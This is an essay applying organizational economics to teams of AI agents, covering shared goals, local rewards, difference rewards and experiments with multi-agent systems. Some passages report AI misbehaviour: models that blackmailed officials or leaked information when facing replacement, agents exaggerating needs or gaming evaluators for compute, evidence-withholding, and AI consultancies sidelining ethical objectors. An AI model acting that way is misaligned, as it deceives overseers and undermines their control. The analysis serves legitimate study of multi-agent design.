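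Team members who share a single payoff, *ω*, have no reason to mislead each other once the team has found its best rules. If a member could gain by sending a misleading message, that message would have to raise *ω*, so the rules would not have been the best ones. Groves (1973) writes in *Incentives in Teams* that the standard team problem involves no conflict of interest and therefore no incentive problem. Groves and Radner could therefore ignore incentives when they looked for the rules that maximize a team's expected total output.

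However, a common payoff does not guarantee that the members find the best rules. Suppose two units can each keep their records in an old format or a new one. The team gains 1 if both use the old format, 2 if both use the new one and nothing if they differ. If both now use the old format, neither can improve the result by switching alone. Economists call this a suboptimal Nash equilibrium. Shared values make the problem easier to solve, because either unit can propose the new format and the other has no reason to suspect a trick. But they do not guarantee a solution, so Dai went too far in including such outcomes among the costs that shared values would eliminate.

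The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman, that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". A team whose members share a goal may therefore still need someone at the centre. *Incentive-Based Decentralization*, by Pratt and Zeckhauser, describes an arrangement in which a central authority works out what each member should report and do. The members cooperate automatically, within the limits and costs of passing information.

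### The worked example without a private stake

Setting *k* to 0 in the worked example turns the boss and the division into a team. The division's inflation, *kw*, falls to zero at any weight, and the division loses no work. The boss can give the report a weight of 0.8, which makes the best use of it, without having to promise a lower weight. Her total loss is 1.60, compared with 2.88 when *k* is 2 and 6.72 when *k* is 4.

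Better measurement made things worse when *k* was 4, but it no longer can. Removing all the noise from the report now lowers the loss from 1.60 to zero.

The loss of 1.60 remains until someone removes that noise, because an honest division can still be wrong about its own project. The example also assumes that the boss receives the exact figure, understands it, acts on it at once and has time to read every report. The table relaxes these assumptions one at a time, using hypothetical numbers and keeping the division honest.

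| Difficulty | Assumption | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | The boss reads an exact report and acts at once | 1.60 |
| Misunderstanding | The boss misreads reports, which doubles the variance of the noise to 4 | 2.67 |
| Delay | Conditions change, so a project's value when funded has a correlation of 0.9 with its value when reported | 2.82 |
| Communication | The division can say only "above average" or "below average" (values and noise follow a bell curve) | 3.93 |
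| Computation | The boss has time to read only half the reports and gives the other projects the usual budget | 4.80 |

The modest delay costs almost as much as a private stake of 2 did. Having too little time to read costs considerably more.

AI systems might reduce these losses too. Patel expected "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", because copies could exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting them into words. A central AI could also handle far more reports than a person, although he acknowledged that the available computer chips would limit it. He suggested that a firm might restrict its AIs to short messages, since compressing information forces the sender to work out what matters. These gains would come from faster and clearer communication rather than from a common goal, so they need separate evidence.

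### Loyal divisions that cannot talk

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this issue when he discussed the post with Dai. He found the argument compelling for AGIs that reliably try to do what a person wants, but thought that problems caused by unevenly spread information would remain. He had not been at odds with the aims of the large companies where he had worked, but their plans were too large and complex to understand easily. Explaining all of a company's plan to everyone might take too much effort even if every worker were loyal.

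Dai thought these costs were much smaller than those caused by different values. To limit them, he proposed an idea borrowed from Hanson, in which each division would run much like a separate company and a chief executive would look for the rare occasions when coordinating them brings a gain. For example, she might have the divisions charge each other efficient prices instead of the most profitable ones. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the larger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had said that many other factors affect coordination and Dai could not find where Hanson had listed them.

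Dai's proposal is essentially Williamson's selective intervention, in which a central authority leaves divisions alone most of the time and steps in when it helps. Milgrom and Roberts thought this could not work because people would lobby for interventions that benefit them. Divisions with no private stake would not do this, so the proposal answers their objection if the divisions really share one goal.

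It works less well when divisions need to coordinate all the time. The two divisions that make washing machines show how much is at stake. A shared goal means that each manager cares equally about both divisions, so *λ* is ½. If they can talk freely, they tell each other the truth and choose the best sizes. If they cannot talk, each knows only what his own customers want and has to guess what the other will do. His best choice is then

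*d*₁ = *θ*₁/(1 + 2*δ*)

which stays closer to the standard size the more coordination matters. When *δ* is 1 and his customers want 10 litres extra, he adds 3.3. With full information he would have added 6 if the other region was average.

The table gives the extra loss compared with full information, on the earlier scale of 100, assuming every local taste within a fixed range is equally likely. "One word" means each manager can tell the other only whether his customers want a larger or smaller drum than standard. The last row repeats figures from the model by Alonso and colleagues, in which the managers can say whatever they like but exaggerate.

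| Managers' aims | Communication | *δ* = 0.1 | *δ* = 1 | *δ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal (*λ* = 0.5) | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared goal (*λ* = 0.5) | One word | 0.6 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| Shared goal (*λ* = 0.5) | None | 2.4 | 26.7 | 43.3 |
| Mostly selfish (*λ* = 0.9) | None | 2.9 | 32.6 | 47.5 |
| Mostly selfish (*λ* = 0.9) | Free talk | 1.2 | 7.8 | 7.7 |

When coordination matters little, Dai's loyal divisions lose only 2.4 by never talking. When it matters a great deal, they lose 43.3, far more than mostly selfish managers lose if they can talk. In this example, communication matters more than shared goals. But loyal managers get more out of each message, because they can include as much detail as the channel can carry, while selfish managers have to stay vague to be believed.

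Real AI units would rarely be completely cut off from each other, so the rows with no communication are an extreme case. Those rows show why counting only the losses from conflicting values can make a team look better coordinated than it is.

### Identical copies with opposing interests

Dai, Patel and Shulman all relied on copying to produce workers who want the same thing, but copies of a mind can want different things. Suppose a company runs two copies of one AI, each in charge of a project, and can fund only one project. Each copy has the goal "get my project funded", but "my project" refers to a different project for each, so their goals conflict. In the worked example, copying a division with a private stake of 4 produces two divisions with private stakes of 4, and each inflates its report by 3.2.

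If both copies instead had the goal "fund whichever project adds more to the company's profit", then with the same information they would rank the projects alike, and the one in charge of the weaker project would report its weakness and give up the money. Two AIs with nothing else in common could share this goal just as well. Whether units share a goal therefore depends on whether they aim for the same outcome in the world, not on how similar their minds are.

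Shulman recognized this distinction, contrasting the members of a superorganism, who accept deletion when a fresh copy can do better, with "self-concerned" emulations, who would rather escape. A reader commenting on Hanson's post made the same point, arguing that copies who all put the individual first would gain little from sharing that value. Shulman added that even a self-concerned emulation might want its copies not to be self-concerned. An emulation A that creates B and C and cares equally about both will usually get more of what it wants if B and C care equally about each other.

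Giving copies a shared goal can be hard. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, pointed out in *AGIs as collectives* (2020) that AGIs in a group may start out identical and still have different goals. If developers trained each one separately, the AGIs may cooperate only when it serves their own goals. Training the group on its joint result is difficult because developers may not be able to tell which member improved it. Rasmusen and Zenger identified the same problem in large human teams. Ngo also described how an agent that starts to learn a useful skill can get in the others' way at first, which lowers the group's reward and teaches the agent to stop trying.

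Copying helps more with the other half of Radner's definition, which requires common beliefs. Suppose a division wants only what is best for the firm but thinks the average project is worth 2, while the boss thinks it is worth 0. Given the same report, the division's estimate is 0.4 higher than hers. The division could correct what it sees as her mistake by inflating the report by 0.5, which would be an influence activity with no selfish motive. Copies of one AI start with the same beliefs, so they should have fewer disagreements of this kind.

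They may also make the same mistakes. Averaging two reports on a project lowers the boss's loss from 1.60 to 0.89 if their errors are independent, but she learns nothing new from the second report if two copies make an identical error.

Hanson saw a further difficulty in keeping copies alike. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be hard to merge again, and the copy that does best across all tasks may be much worse at each than a specialist. Copies' values may also drift apart as they adapt to local circumstances, and he thought that detecting and removing the differences could be expensive. Shulman's regular replacements would limit the drift, but they would also discard what each copy had learned. Shulman allowed for saving a new version after a copy has learned something useful, but the operator would then have to test that version's loyalties again.

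A boss also cannot safely act as if *k* is 0 until she has good reason to believe it. Ngo responded to Dai's post by asking how anyone would know that an AGI was aligned before handing it all of an organization's resources. Suppose one division in twenty has a private stake of 4 and the boss cannot tell which. If she keeps the weight of 0.8 and subtracts the average inflation from every report, the average loss rises from 1.60 to 2.17, and the nineteen honest divisions get slightly less than their reports justify.

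## How could local objectives and partial information bring influence costs back?

A company might build all its AI agents to want the same outcome and still make them rivals through how it trains, instructs or funds them. Agents that agree on the goal can also disagree about the facts. In either case, an agent may start to sway decisions even though nobody meant to give it interests of its own.

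### Training on local measures

Developers often train AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gradually does more of whatever earns a higher score. When agents share a goal, the natural score is the whole organization's result. But as in Rasmusen and Zenger's large teams, the other agents' luck obscures what any one agent contributed.

Suppose an organization has 100 subunits, and each subunit's results contain independent random noise with a variance of 4. One subunit wants to know whether a new method works better than its old one. From its own results, it can estimate the difference with a typical error of 0.5 after trying each method 32 times. The noise in the organization's total has a variance of 400, so an equally precise estimate from the total takes 3,200 trials of each method.

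Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that any method that learns only from the total has this problem in the worst case. In their simplest example, each of *n* agents chooses between two actions, one of which earns a point. The total can take only *n* + 1 different values, so a single trial reveals little about which agents chose correctly, and the number of trials has to grow roughly in proportion to *n*. If each agent has its own score and directly affects only a few others, the number can grow as slowly as the logarithm of *n*. For 100,000 traffic lights that learn when to change, Bagnell and Ng suggested that learning from the total might take on the order of 100,000 days, though their exact formula guarantees a minimum of only about 2,800 days, or more than seven years.

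Designers therefore have a good reason to give each agent a local objective, a measure of success that covers only its own task. This does no harm in Bagnell and Ng's simplest example, because no agent affects another, so agents that maximize their own scores also maximize the total. An agent gains a private stake when its score depends on someone else's decision. Suppose a coding agent is scored on how many of its programs work, and it does better with more computing power. An orchestrator, an AI agent that divides a task among other agents and judges their results, decides how much computing power each one gets. Training then reinforces any way of writing reports that gets the coding agent a larger share. In the worked example, *k* is the amount by which one more unit of computing power raises the agent's score.

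A designer can reduce this stake by adding a fraction of everyone else's results to the agent's own score. The table uses the 100 subunits and assumes that when one of them gets extra computing power, it gains about as much as the others lose.

| Weight on others' results | Trials needed, compared with own score only | Private stake that remains | Lost work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
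| 0.1 | 2 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 26 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Putting a small weight on others' results takes few extra trials but leaves most of the stake in place, while halving the stake takes 26 times as many trials. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods for teams of AI agents, describes some developers who give the whole team one reward and others who add separate rewards for each agent.

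The difference reward avoids this trade-off in principle. It scores an agent by what the organization achieved with it, minus what the organization would have achieved without it:

difference reward = total with the agent − total without the agent

*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls one version of this the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never been born. The agent cannot change the second term, so anything it does that raises its reward raises the total by the same amount. If the coding agent persuades the orchestrator to give it computing power that others could have used better, both the total and the agent's reward fall. The subtraction also removes the effect of the other 99 subunits' luck, so the agent can learn about as fast as it would from its own score.

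This requires knowing what would have happened on the same occasion without the agent, with everyone else's luck unchanged. If the organization repeated the work without the agent, the other 99 subunits would have new luck, and the noise in the difference would have a variance of 796, about twice that of the total. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), another survey, says that to use difference rewards, developers must either rerun the environment or estimate the outcome with a model. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* adds that, in general, no set of rewards can be both fully aligned with the total and completely free of noise from other agents.

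Teams of AI agents that work in text have an advantage over a factory here, because developers can return to an earlier point and try something else. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced one message in the record of a team's work with an alternative and let the remaining agents finish. In their test, one agent planned how to solve a problem and another carried out the plan. Rankings of alternative messages based on four re-runs had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16. The correlation between two reference rankings was only slightly higher, at 0.73, while rankings from a model trained to predict each message's value reached 0.29. When Chen and colleagues used the re-runs to train the two agents, the team scored 8.28 points higher on a mathematics test than with the better of the rival methods.

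The method is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. If an agent has emailed a customer, nobody can rerun the customer's reaction. Re-runs also take more compute as the record gets longer. With eight re-runs for a task that has five decision points, Chen and colleagues could not compare even two alternatives at each point. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes approximations that need less compute, because straightforward re-runs take too much when agents write at length.

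Larger teams seem to benefit more from this kind of reward. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, used it to train agents on school mathematics problems. A team of nine learned faster with it than with a shared reward, but a team of three showed no detectable difference. This fits the noise calculation, in which each additional agent makes the total less informative.

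Bagnell and Ng suggested another solution, collecting local measures without turning them into local objectives. The designer uses every agent's results to estimate how the agents affect each other, then chooses all their behaviour together to maximize the total. This takes few trials but a lot of computation, and the designer has to know which agents affect which.

All these experiments measured how quickly or how well agents learned their tasks. None tested whether agents with local scores exaggerate their needs to an orchestrator, so that step still rests on reasoning about how the training works.

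### Conflict between roles

A firm can also create a conflict by dividing up the work, as Dessein, Garicano and Gertner (2010) showed in *Organizing for Synergies*. In their model, a firm makes two products, each with its own marketing manager, because marketing requires local knowledge. A single manager runs manufacturing for both, so that he can spot when making the products more alike would save money. Standardized products suit local customers less well, so the firm should standardize only if it saves more than it loses in revenue.

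The owner cannot see how hard the managers work, and therefore pays the manufacturing manager a share *α* of what he saves. To make him care about sales too, she can expose him to a share *γ* of revenue. He then standardizes whenever

saving > (*γ*/*α*) × lost revenue

The manager makes the right decision every time only if his share of revenue, *γ*, equals his share of cost savings, *α*. But revenue also varies for reasons he can't control, and a manager who dislikes risk has to be paid more to accept that risk. Dessein and colleagues proved that the most profitable contract always sets *γ*/*α* between 0 and 1. If the ratio is 0.55, for example, he will standardize to save 6 even though the firm loses 10 in sales. The bias grows as his effort becomes more valuable, because the firm then relies more on narrow incentives.

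The marketing managers' pay depends on their own revenue, so they tend to oppose standardization. If only they know their local markets, they may exaggerate how much standardization would hurt. The firm can make them more honest by weakening their incentives, but then they put in less effort. It can also let them veto standardization, but then it loses every saving that would hurt either product. Dessein and colleagues give the example of AOL Time Warner, which hoped to sell advertising packages across all its media after the merger. Advertising executives in the divisions thought they could get better deals on their own.

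This conflict depends on specialization, hidden effort and a dislike of risk. Dessein and colleagues note that one person who did all the tasks would make the right decision about standardizing. An AI agent doesn't need extra pay to bear risk, so their proof does not apply directly to AI agents. But an agent whose score includes other agents' results gets a noisier signal and needs more trials to learn. Designers may therefore give AI agents narrow scores, much as firms give managers narrow incentives.

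Instructions can have a similar effect without further training. Developers often assign agents separate roles, such as planning, finding information or checking results. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, describe medical systems in which each agent acts as a different specialist or handles one step of a diagnosis. They also compare companies, where incentives come partly from contracts, with systems of AI agents, where incentives come from the reward function.

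Suppose a software company tells one copy of a model to find every security flaw and another to release the product by Friday. If each copy treats its instruction as its goal, the first has a reason to overstate how serious the flaws are, and the second has a reason to understate it. If both treat their instructions as a way to divide the work of making a good product, neither has a reason to misrepresent the flaws. The outcome depends on how the model learned to interpret instructions, and only experiments can settle it. Xian and colleagues note that current models do not play their assigned roles consistently over long exchanges.

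One remedy is to tell each agent the whole organization's goal as well as its own job. This takes a sentence or two, whereas a firm has to pay a manager to accept a broader incentive. But to weigh a security flaw against a delay, the reviewer also has to know how much harm the delay would do, and an agent that learns everything relevant to everyone's work is no longer very specialized. The company could instead give both jobs to one agent, as long as the combined work fits into its context window, the most text a model can take in at once.

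A company may sometimes want its agents to be in conflict. As in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, two agents arguing opposite sides can be useful if the orchestrator can check their evidence. The orchestrator should then treat them as advocates rather than neutral experts.

### Competition for computing power

A company that gives its agents sensible goals may still end up with agents that are good at impressing their evaluators. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel considered letting departments evolve by giving more capital and computing power to those that perform well. The outcome depends on how the company measures performance.

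In a hypothetical company, most agents do work worth 10 and get a score of 10. One agent in a hundred does work worth only 9 but presents it so well that it scores 11. After each round, the company sets the number of copies of each agent in proportion to its score, so the ratio of higher-scoring agents to the others grows by 10 percent. The higher-scoring agents make up about half of the total after 48 rounds and more than 99 percent after 100. Over those 100 rounds, the average value of the work falls from almost 10 to about 9.

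This can happen even if none of these agents wants more copies or knows about the competition. The company cannot solve the problem by subtracting the average exaggeration from every score, because the impressive agents would still rank highest. Selection has an effect only if the agents differ, for example in their instructions, training or experience.

Training can have the same effect within a single agent. Many systems use a router, a program that chooses which of several agents' answers to use. Ben-Gal and Tong studied a rule that rewards only the agent whose answer the router chose. In their example, the router chooses agent 1's answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not that answer is right. Agent 1's contribution is the system's average result minus what agent 2 would have achieved alone.

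| Agent 1's answer | Agent 2's answer | Agent 1's average reward | Agent 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.8 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −0.8 |

When both are right, agent 1 earns 0.8 even though it adds nothing. When only agent 2 is right, agent 1 does damage by getting chosen but loses nothing. Ben-Gal and Tong proved that this rule trains each agent to maximize its own reward from being chosen, including what it takes from its competitors. Having the router ignore the answers when it chooses removes the bias, just as a seniority rule leaves candidates with no reason to lobby, but it also prevents the router from picking the better answer.

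A difference reward would correct the training, but the company would still need a way to divide computing power between departments. Suppose a planning agent and a solving agent produce a value of 1 together and nothing apart. Each has a difference reward of 1, so their rewards add up to twice the value they produced. Ben-Gal and Tong proved that when agents depend on each other in this way, no single number for each agent can account for the value of every possible group. A company that funds departments according to their contributions therefore needs a convention for sharing the credit, and the departments could lobby over that convention too.

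A small conflict over funding can be enough to distort advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who agrees with his boss about which project is best but ignores what she would gain by funding none. When funding none is moderately attractive to her, he tends to recommend projects that will look good to her, even if another would be better for them both. An AI department that needs a project approved would have the same reason to propose whatever is easiest to approve.

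Auditors could check the work itself by reading an AI agent's complete work record, which the factory director could never do with Ruth and Daniel. If auditors in the hypothetical company only correct an exaggerated score to its true value of 9, they have to check more than half of the work before the ordinary agents do better. If the company gives no copies in the next round to an agent caught exaggerating, checking about 9 percent is enough. Auditors who miss half of the exaggerations would need to check twice as much. A heavy penalty also hurts agents that made honest mistakes. The auditors are also judges, so agents may become good at producing records that satisfy them.

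The company can also conceal who will judge the work, as the two Chinese provinces did with their officials. Suppose the company draws one of three judges at random after the work is finished, and the presentation that adds 2 points impresses only one of them. The impressive agents then score 9.67 on average, less than the ordinary agents' 10. If the three judges are copies of one model, the same presentation works on all of them and drawing one at random doesn't help. The judges therefore must all be able to recognize good work but be misled by different things.

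### The same goal with different beliefs

Agents with no private stake may still try to influence each other because they disagree about the facts. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, studied an adviser who has the same preferences as his boss but a different prior belief, meaning a different view of what is likely before either sees any evidence. Each knows the other's view, but the disagreement alone doesn't change either one's mind. The adviser can search for evidence at his own expense. He can't falsify what he finds, but he can withhold it, and the boss doesn't know whether he found anything.

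The adviser could be the division in the earlier example, which thinks the average project is worth 2 while the boss thinks it is worth 0. When both see the evidence and give it the usual weight of 0.8, the division's estimate is always 0.4 above the boss's. If the evidence puts a project at −0.5, the boss would set the budget at −0.4, while the division thinks the right budget is 0. The division therefore withholds the evidence, which keeps the budget close to 0. If the evidence puts the project at −3, the division thinks the budget should be −2, so it reports the evidence, although the boss will then set the budget at −2.4.

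The division therefore withholds mildly unwelcome evidence but reports very bad news. If half of its searches succeed, it withholds findings between about −1.1 and −0.1. The boss would expect about one finding in eight to fall in that range. When the division reports nothing, she knows it may be withholding unwelcome evidence, so she sets the budget at −0.05.

Disagreement also makes the division search harder for evidence. Evidence is worth 6.4 to an adviser who agrees with the boss, because it reduces the error in the budget. The division also expects evidence to bring the boss closer to its own view, so it values evidence at 10.24 even if she will see everything it finds. If she might not see everything, she will be suspicious when the division reports nothing, and avoiding that suspicion adds at least 0.2 to the value of evidence.

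Che and Kartik concluded that a boss should choose an adviser who disagrees with her at least a little. An adviser who disagrees slightly withholds hardly any information but still works harder. She should also be careful about letting the adviser make the decision himself, because with nobody to persuade, he might search less.

This advantage depends on the adviser paying for the search himself. An AI agent that fully shares the organization's goal would weigh the cost of computing power as the organization does, so it would already search as much as is worthwhile. Disagreement would make it search too much. For instance, it might spend computing power worth 8 on evidence worth only 6.4 to the boss. The extra searching and the withheld evidence would both be influence costs, even though the agent has nothing to gain for itself.

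Removing every private motive can cause a different problem. *Motives and implementation* compares experts who care only about making the right public decision with experts who also want their own recommendation accepted. When experts care only about the decision, every procedure for collecting their advice has a stable outcome in which they miss the best one, like the two units that both keep using the old record format. When they also want their recommendation accepted, at least one procedure has the best decision as its only stable outcome.

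Copies of one AI with different experience may differ only in their evidence, which is not disagreement in Che and Kartik's sense. Suppose two copies both start by believing that the average project is worth 0, and each receives a separate report on the same project. The reports give values of 5 and 1, so the copies estimate 4 and 0.8. Once they exchange reports, both estimate 2.67. Neither has a reason to withhold its report, because each expects the other to draw the same conclusion from it.

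The disagreement is harder to resolve if a copy has kept a conclusion but lost the evidence for it. This could happen when developers train copies further on different data, or when a copy keeps only a short summary of a long task. The copy may then be confident that a certain kind of project succeeds but unable to show why. Another copy can't tell how much evidence supports this confidence, or whether it has already counted some of that evidence itself. Different training or instructions could also lead copies to interpret the same evidence differently. Che and Kartik suggest that psychology and culture have this effect in people.

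Patel expected a central AI to absorb what its specialized copies had learned, through summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to the model. If this works, it would resolve many disagreements by restoring shared knowledge, but Patel was describing a possible future technology.

A simpler remedy is to log every search automatically. In Che and Kartik's model, the division can withhold a finding only because the boss doesn't know whether it has one. With a log, the boss would know, and AI agents already produce such records more easily than people do. Logging would not stop the division from searching too much, since persuasion is still worthwhile when the boss sees all the evidence, or from choosing searches that it expects to support its view.

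### AI agents as employees

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, make a broader case for applying the economics of employment to AI agents. They consider a supervisor, possibly an AI itself, that divides a task among other agents and combines their answers. They argue that economics already has the right tools for cases where the agents know things the supervisor doesn't and have goals that conflict with the supervisor's.

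Agents have private information because developers give them different instructions, tools and documents, and because the agents don't automatically share what they learn. An AI supervisor could try to read everything, but its context window is limited and models tend to lose information in long texts. Some of an agent's reasoning also happens in internal calculations that nobody can interpret reliably. To the objection that better technology will solve this, Rauba and colleagues reply that monitoring would still take substantial resources, and that if it didn't, there would be little reason to delegate. Random audits avoid the need to read everything, but they can't reveal reasoning that leaves no readable record.

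The evidence for conflicting goals is more limited. Rauba and colleagues present no new experiments, but cite simulations in which AI models that faced replacement blackmailed officials or leaked information, and other tests in which models deceived people. In the cases they discuss most, models deceive a human. They describe their extension to AI agents that deceive an AI supervisor as forward-looking, so that part of their case still rests on argument.

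They trace the conflict mainly to goals that AI systems acquire on their own, such as self-preservation. Local scores, narrow roles and competition for computing power could produce similar behaviour in agents without any such goal. Which remedies make sense depends on the cause. Rauba and colleagues list tournaments among the mechanisms worth adapting for AI agents, but the contest between Ruth and Daniel was also a tournament, and it gave them a reason to polish their credentials.

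Even when agents' incentives are fully aligned, honest reporting also depends on the agents starting from the same beliefs, or on the supervisor being able to see what they have found. Rauba and colleagues say that private information causes no trouble under full alignment, because agents will then report truthfully. But the adviser in Che and Kartik's model withholds evidence from his boss even though they have exactly the same preferences over decisions.

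## What do experiments with groups of AI agents show?

Most experiments with groups of AI agents measure how well the agents solve problems together. A direct test of influence would instead give one agent something to gain from another's decision and measure what it does to sway that decision. The existing experiments still show how agents behave, and what goes wrong, when their interests don't conflict.

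*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) describes several ways agents under one organization's control can fail as a group. Agents may pursue separate objectives at the organization's expense, which would include influence activities. But they may also misunderstand each other, reinforce each other's errors, or all make the same mistake because they run on similar models. These other failures can harm decisions as much as lobbying does, so bad decisions in an experiment are not necessarily the result of influence activities.

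### Agents that give up their share

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of easy cooperation. In its experiment, four copies of one model had to make a decision together. The facts that all four knew pointed to a wrong answer, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't. An agent that relied on its own knowledge would usually choose wrongly, so the group had to pool its facts. Each agent could read only one message, but it could give this right to another agent. An agent that collected enough of these rights could read every message, and the paper calls such an agent a hub.

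Most agents transferred their rights. A hub formed in about a third of the runs, and accuracy was 18 percentage points higher than in groups that could not transfer rights. For each group, the table shows how many agents could have worked alone using the same amount of generated text.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Cost, in independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 50% | 20.3 |
| Free transfers | 68% | 21.3 |
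| Free transfers after a round of planning | 82% | 18.3 |
| Hub chosen by the researchers | 86% | 11.3 |

These agents had no private stake, because nobody scored them separately and an agent lost nothing by giving up its right to read. Department heads do have something to lose, and they rarely hand over their budgets so readily. The experiment shows that at least one model can behave like the teams in team theory, whose members care only about the common result, but it doesn't test influence activities.

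Even so, the groups that organized themselves used about two thirds of their text for coordination, mostly negotiating transfers and otherwise waiting for the hub. These were not influence costs, because all the agents wanted the same outcome. A researcher who took long negotiations as a sign of office politics would have misread these groups.

The result also depends on the model. Of the six models that He and colleagues tested, only one regularly formed hubs. Another did so in fewer than 5 percent of runs, and the other four never did. Allowing transfers raised accuracy by less than 4 points for these five models. They weren't necessarily selfish, since in one task that He and colleagues traced in detail, agents running two of them passed on single facts instead of appointing a reader.

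Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared self-organized groups with a designed hierarchy. In the hierarchy, one agent analysed the task and assigned a role to each of the others. In the arrangement that worked best, the agents took turns in a fixed order. Each read the finished work of those before it, then chose a role for itself or sat out. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI judge scored the hierarchy 0.767 and the turn-taking agents 0.875, which is 14 percent higher. With two other models, the difference was about 12 percent.

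Agents did badly when they worked completely independently. In a smaller trial with a different model, agents that chose their roles at the same time scored 0.503, compared with 0.640 under a coordinator and 0.724 when they took turns. Dochkina attributes the low score to agents duplicating roles because they could not see what the others were doing. The effect of letting agents choose their roles also depended on the model. In a separate comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5 percent higher when its agents chose their own roles than when they had fixed ones, while GLM-5 scored 9.6 percent lower.

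The design gave the agents no reason to engage in internal politics, because no agent gained from getting one role instead of another. Dochkina's explanation for the hierarchy's loss concerns what each agent could see. The comparison therefore tests coordination, not influence. The study also has a single author and uses artificial tasks, and AI judges did all the scoring. In a further test with a cheaper model, quality held steady as groups grew from 64 to 256 agents. But these were the simplest tasks in the study, and about 45 percent of the agents in the largest groups did nothing.

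### Misleading each other without a motive

Agents with no private stake can still mislead each other. In an experiment by He and colleagues, groups of agents that debated the same kind of decision for two rounds were right 69 percent of the time. Groups whose agents only passed on their own facts were right 96 percent of the time and generated less text. The debaters had drawn conclusions from only some of the facts, and the agents reading them adopted those conclusions instead of learning the facts they lacked. In one run, an argument misled even an agent that already had every fact.

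Reid and colleagues call agents' tendency to reinforce each other's errors "conformity bias." It affects the decision much as influence activities do, but no agent intends it or gains from it. It is also simpler to remedy, because agents with nothing to hide will share their evidence before their opinions if asked.

Another experiment by He and colleagues bears more directly on the problem of local objectives. Groups of small models searched a collection of documents for contradictions, and each group submitted everything its members reported. The researchers trained the agents with different rewards and measured precision, the share of reported contradictions that were real.

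| What the training rewarded | Precision, four agents | Precision, eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no training) | 33% | 34% |
| Each agent's own success | 12% | 9% |
| The whole team's score | 15% | 16% |
| Each agent's contribution to the team's score | 58% | 50% |

Agents that learned from their own success reported more contradictions, but fewer of them were real. He and colleagues explain that an agent scored on its own success gains from making claims it has little confidence in, while the errors harm the whole group. The reward that worked best averages what an agent's reports add to every possible subgroup of the team, so a wrong claim lowers the reward of the agent that made it.

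These agents resemble the division that inflates its report, except that no boss used their reports to make a decision they had a stake in. The experiment found a related failure, in which a local objective made reports less reliable even though the agents were not competing to influence a decision. A shared team reward lowered precision almost as much, because every agent received the same reward, which hid what each had contributed. The training was short and the models were small, so larger models may respond differently.

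### Narrow tasks and forgotten rules

A company that gives its agents one goal can still lose part of that goal when it divides up the work. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere compared groups of agents with single agents running the same model.

The experiments used two kinds of organization. In an AI consultancy, agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web searcher emailed each other and wrote a proposal for a client. Its ten assignments came from cases in which American federal agencies had taken action against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that a real lender had met through discriminatory lending. In an AI software team, a project manager divided the work among coders, who approved each other's results. One of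 its two tasks was to recommend the news articles that would attract the most views, but false stories tended to attract more views than true ones. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Shen and colleagues scored how well each system met its business goal and how well it behaved. For the consultancy, an AI grader checked the proposals against Anthropic's published behaviour rules for its Claude models. For the software team, the researchers counted false articles recommended and sepsis cases missed. The table shows the organization's score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1, for an older and a newer version of Claude.

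| Setting | Business goal, Opus 4.1 | Behaviour, Opus 4.1 | Business goal, Opus 4.5 | Behaviour, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, the organizations met business goals better than single agents but behaved worse in all three settings. Single agents refused consulting assignments more often, and a refusal earned a perfect behaviour score, but this explained only about 22 percent of the difference in behaviour. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them also judged the organizations' work less ethical, scoring it 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work.

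The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with narrow assignments, such as financial projections or web searches, did not consider constraints that were not in those assignments. Single agents, which had the whole problem in front of them, always considered ethics explicitly. Some consultants with broader roles raised concerns, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, one coder had built a fairly balanced ranking system but approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation.

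Daniel might engage in office politics by keeping Ruth away from the director so that he can win the post. The AI consultants also cut objectors out of the conversation, but they had no post to win. They all worked on the same proposal, nobody scored or funded them separately, and they gained nothing when their own view prevailed. They were also not trying to change the mind of anyone with authority over them. The agent that wrote the final proposal got a one-sided account, as a lobbied boss would, but through neglect. Lobbying would require an agent to benefit from the decision and to withhold the objection for that reason.

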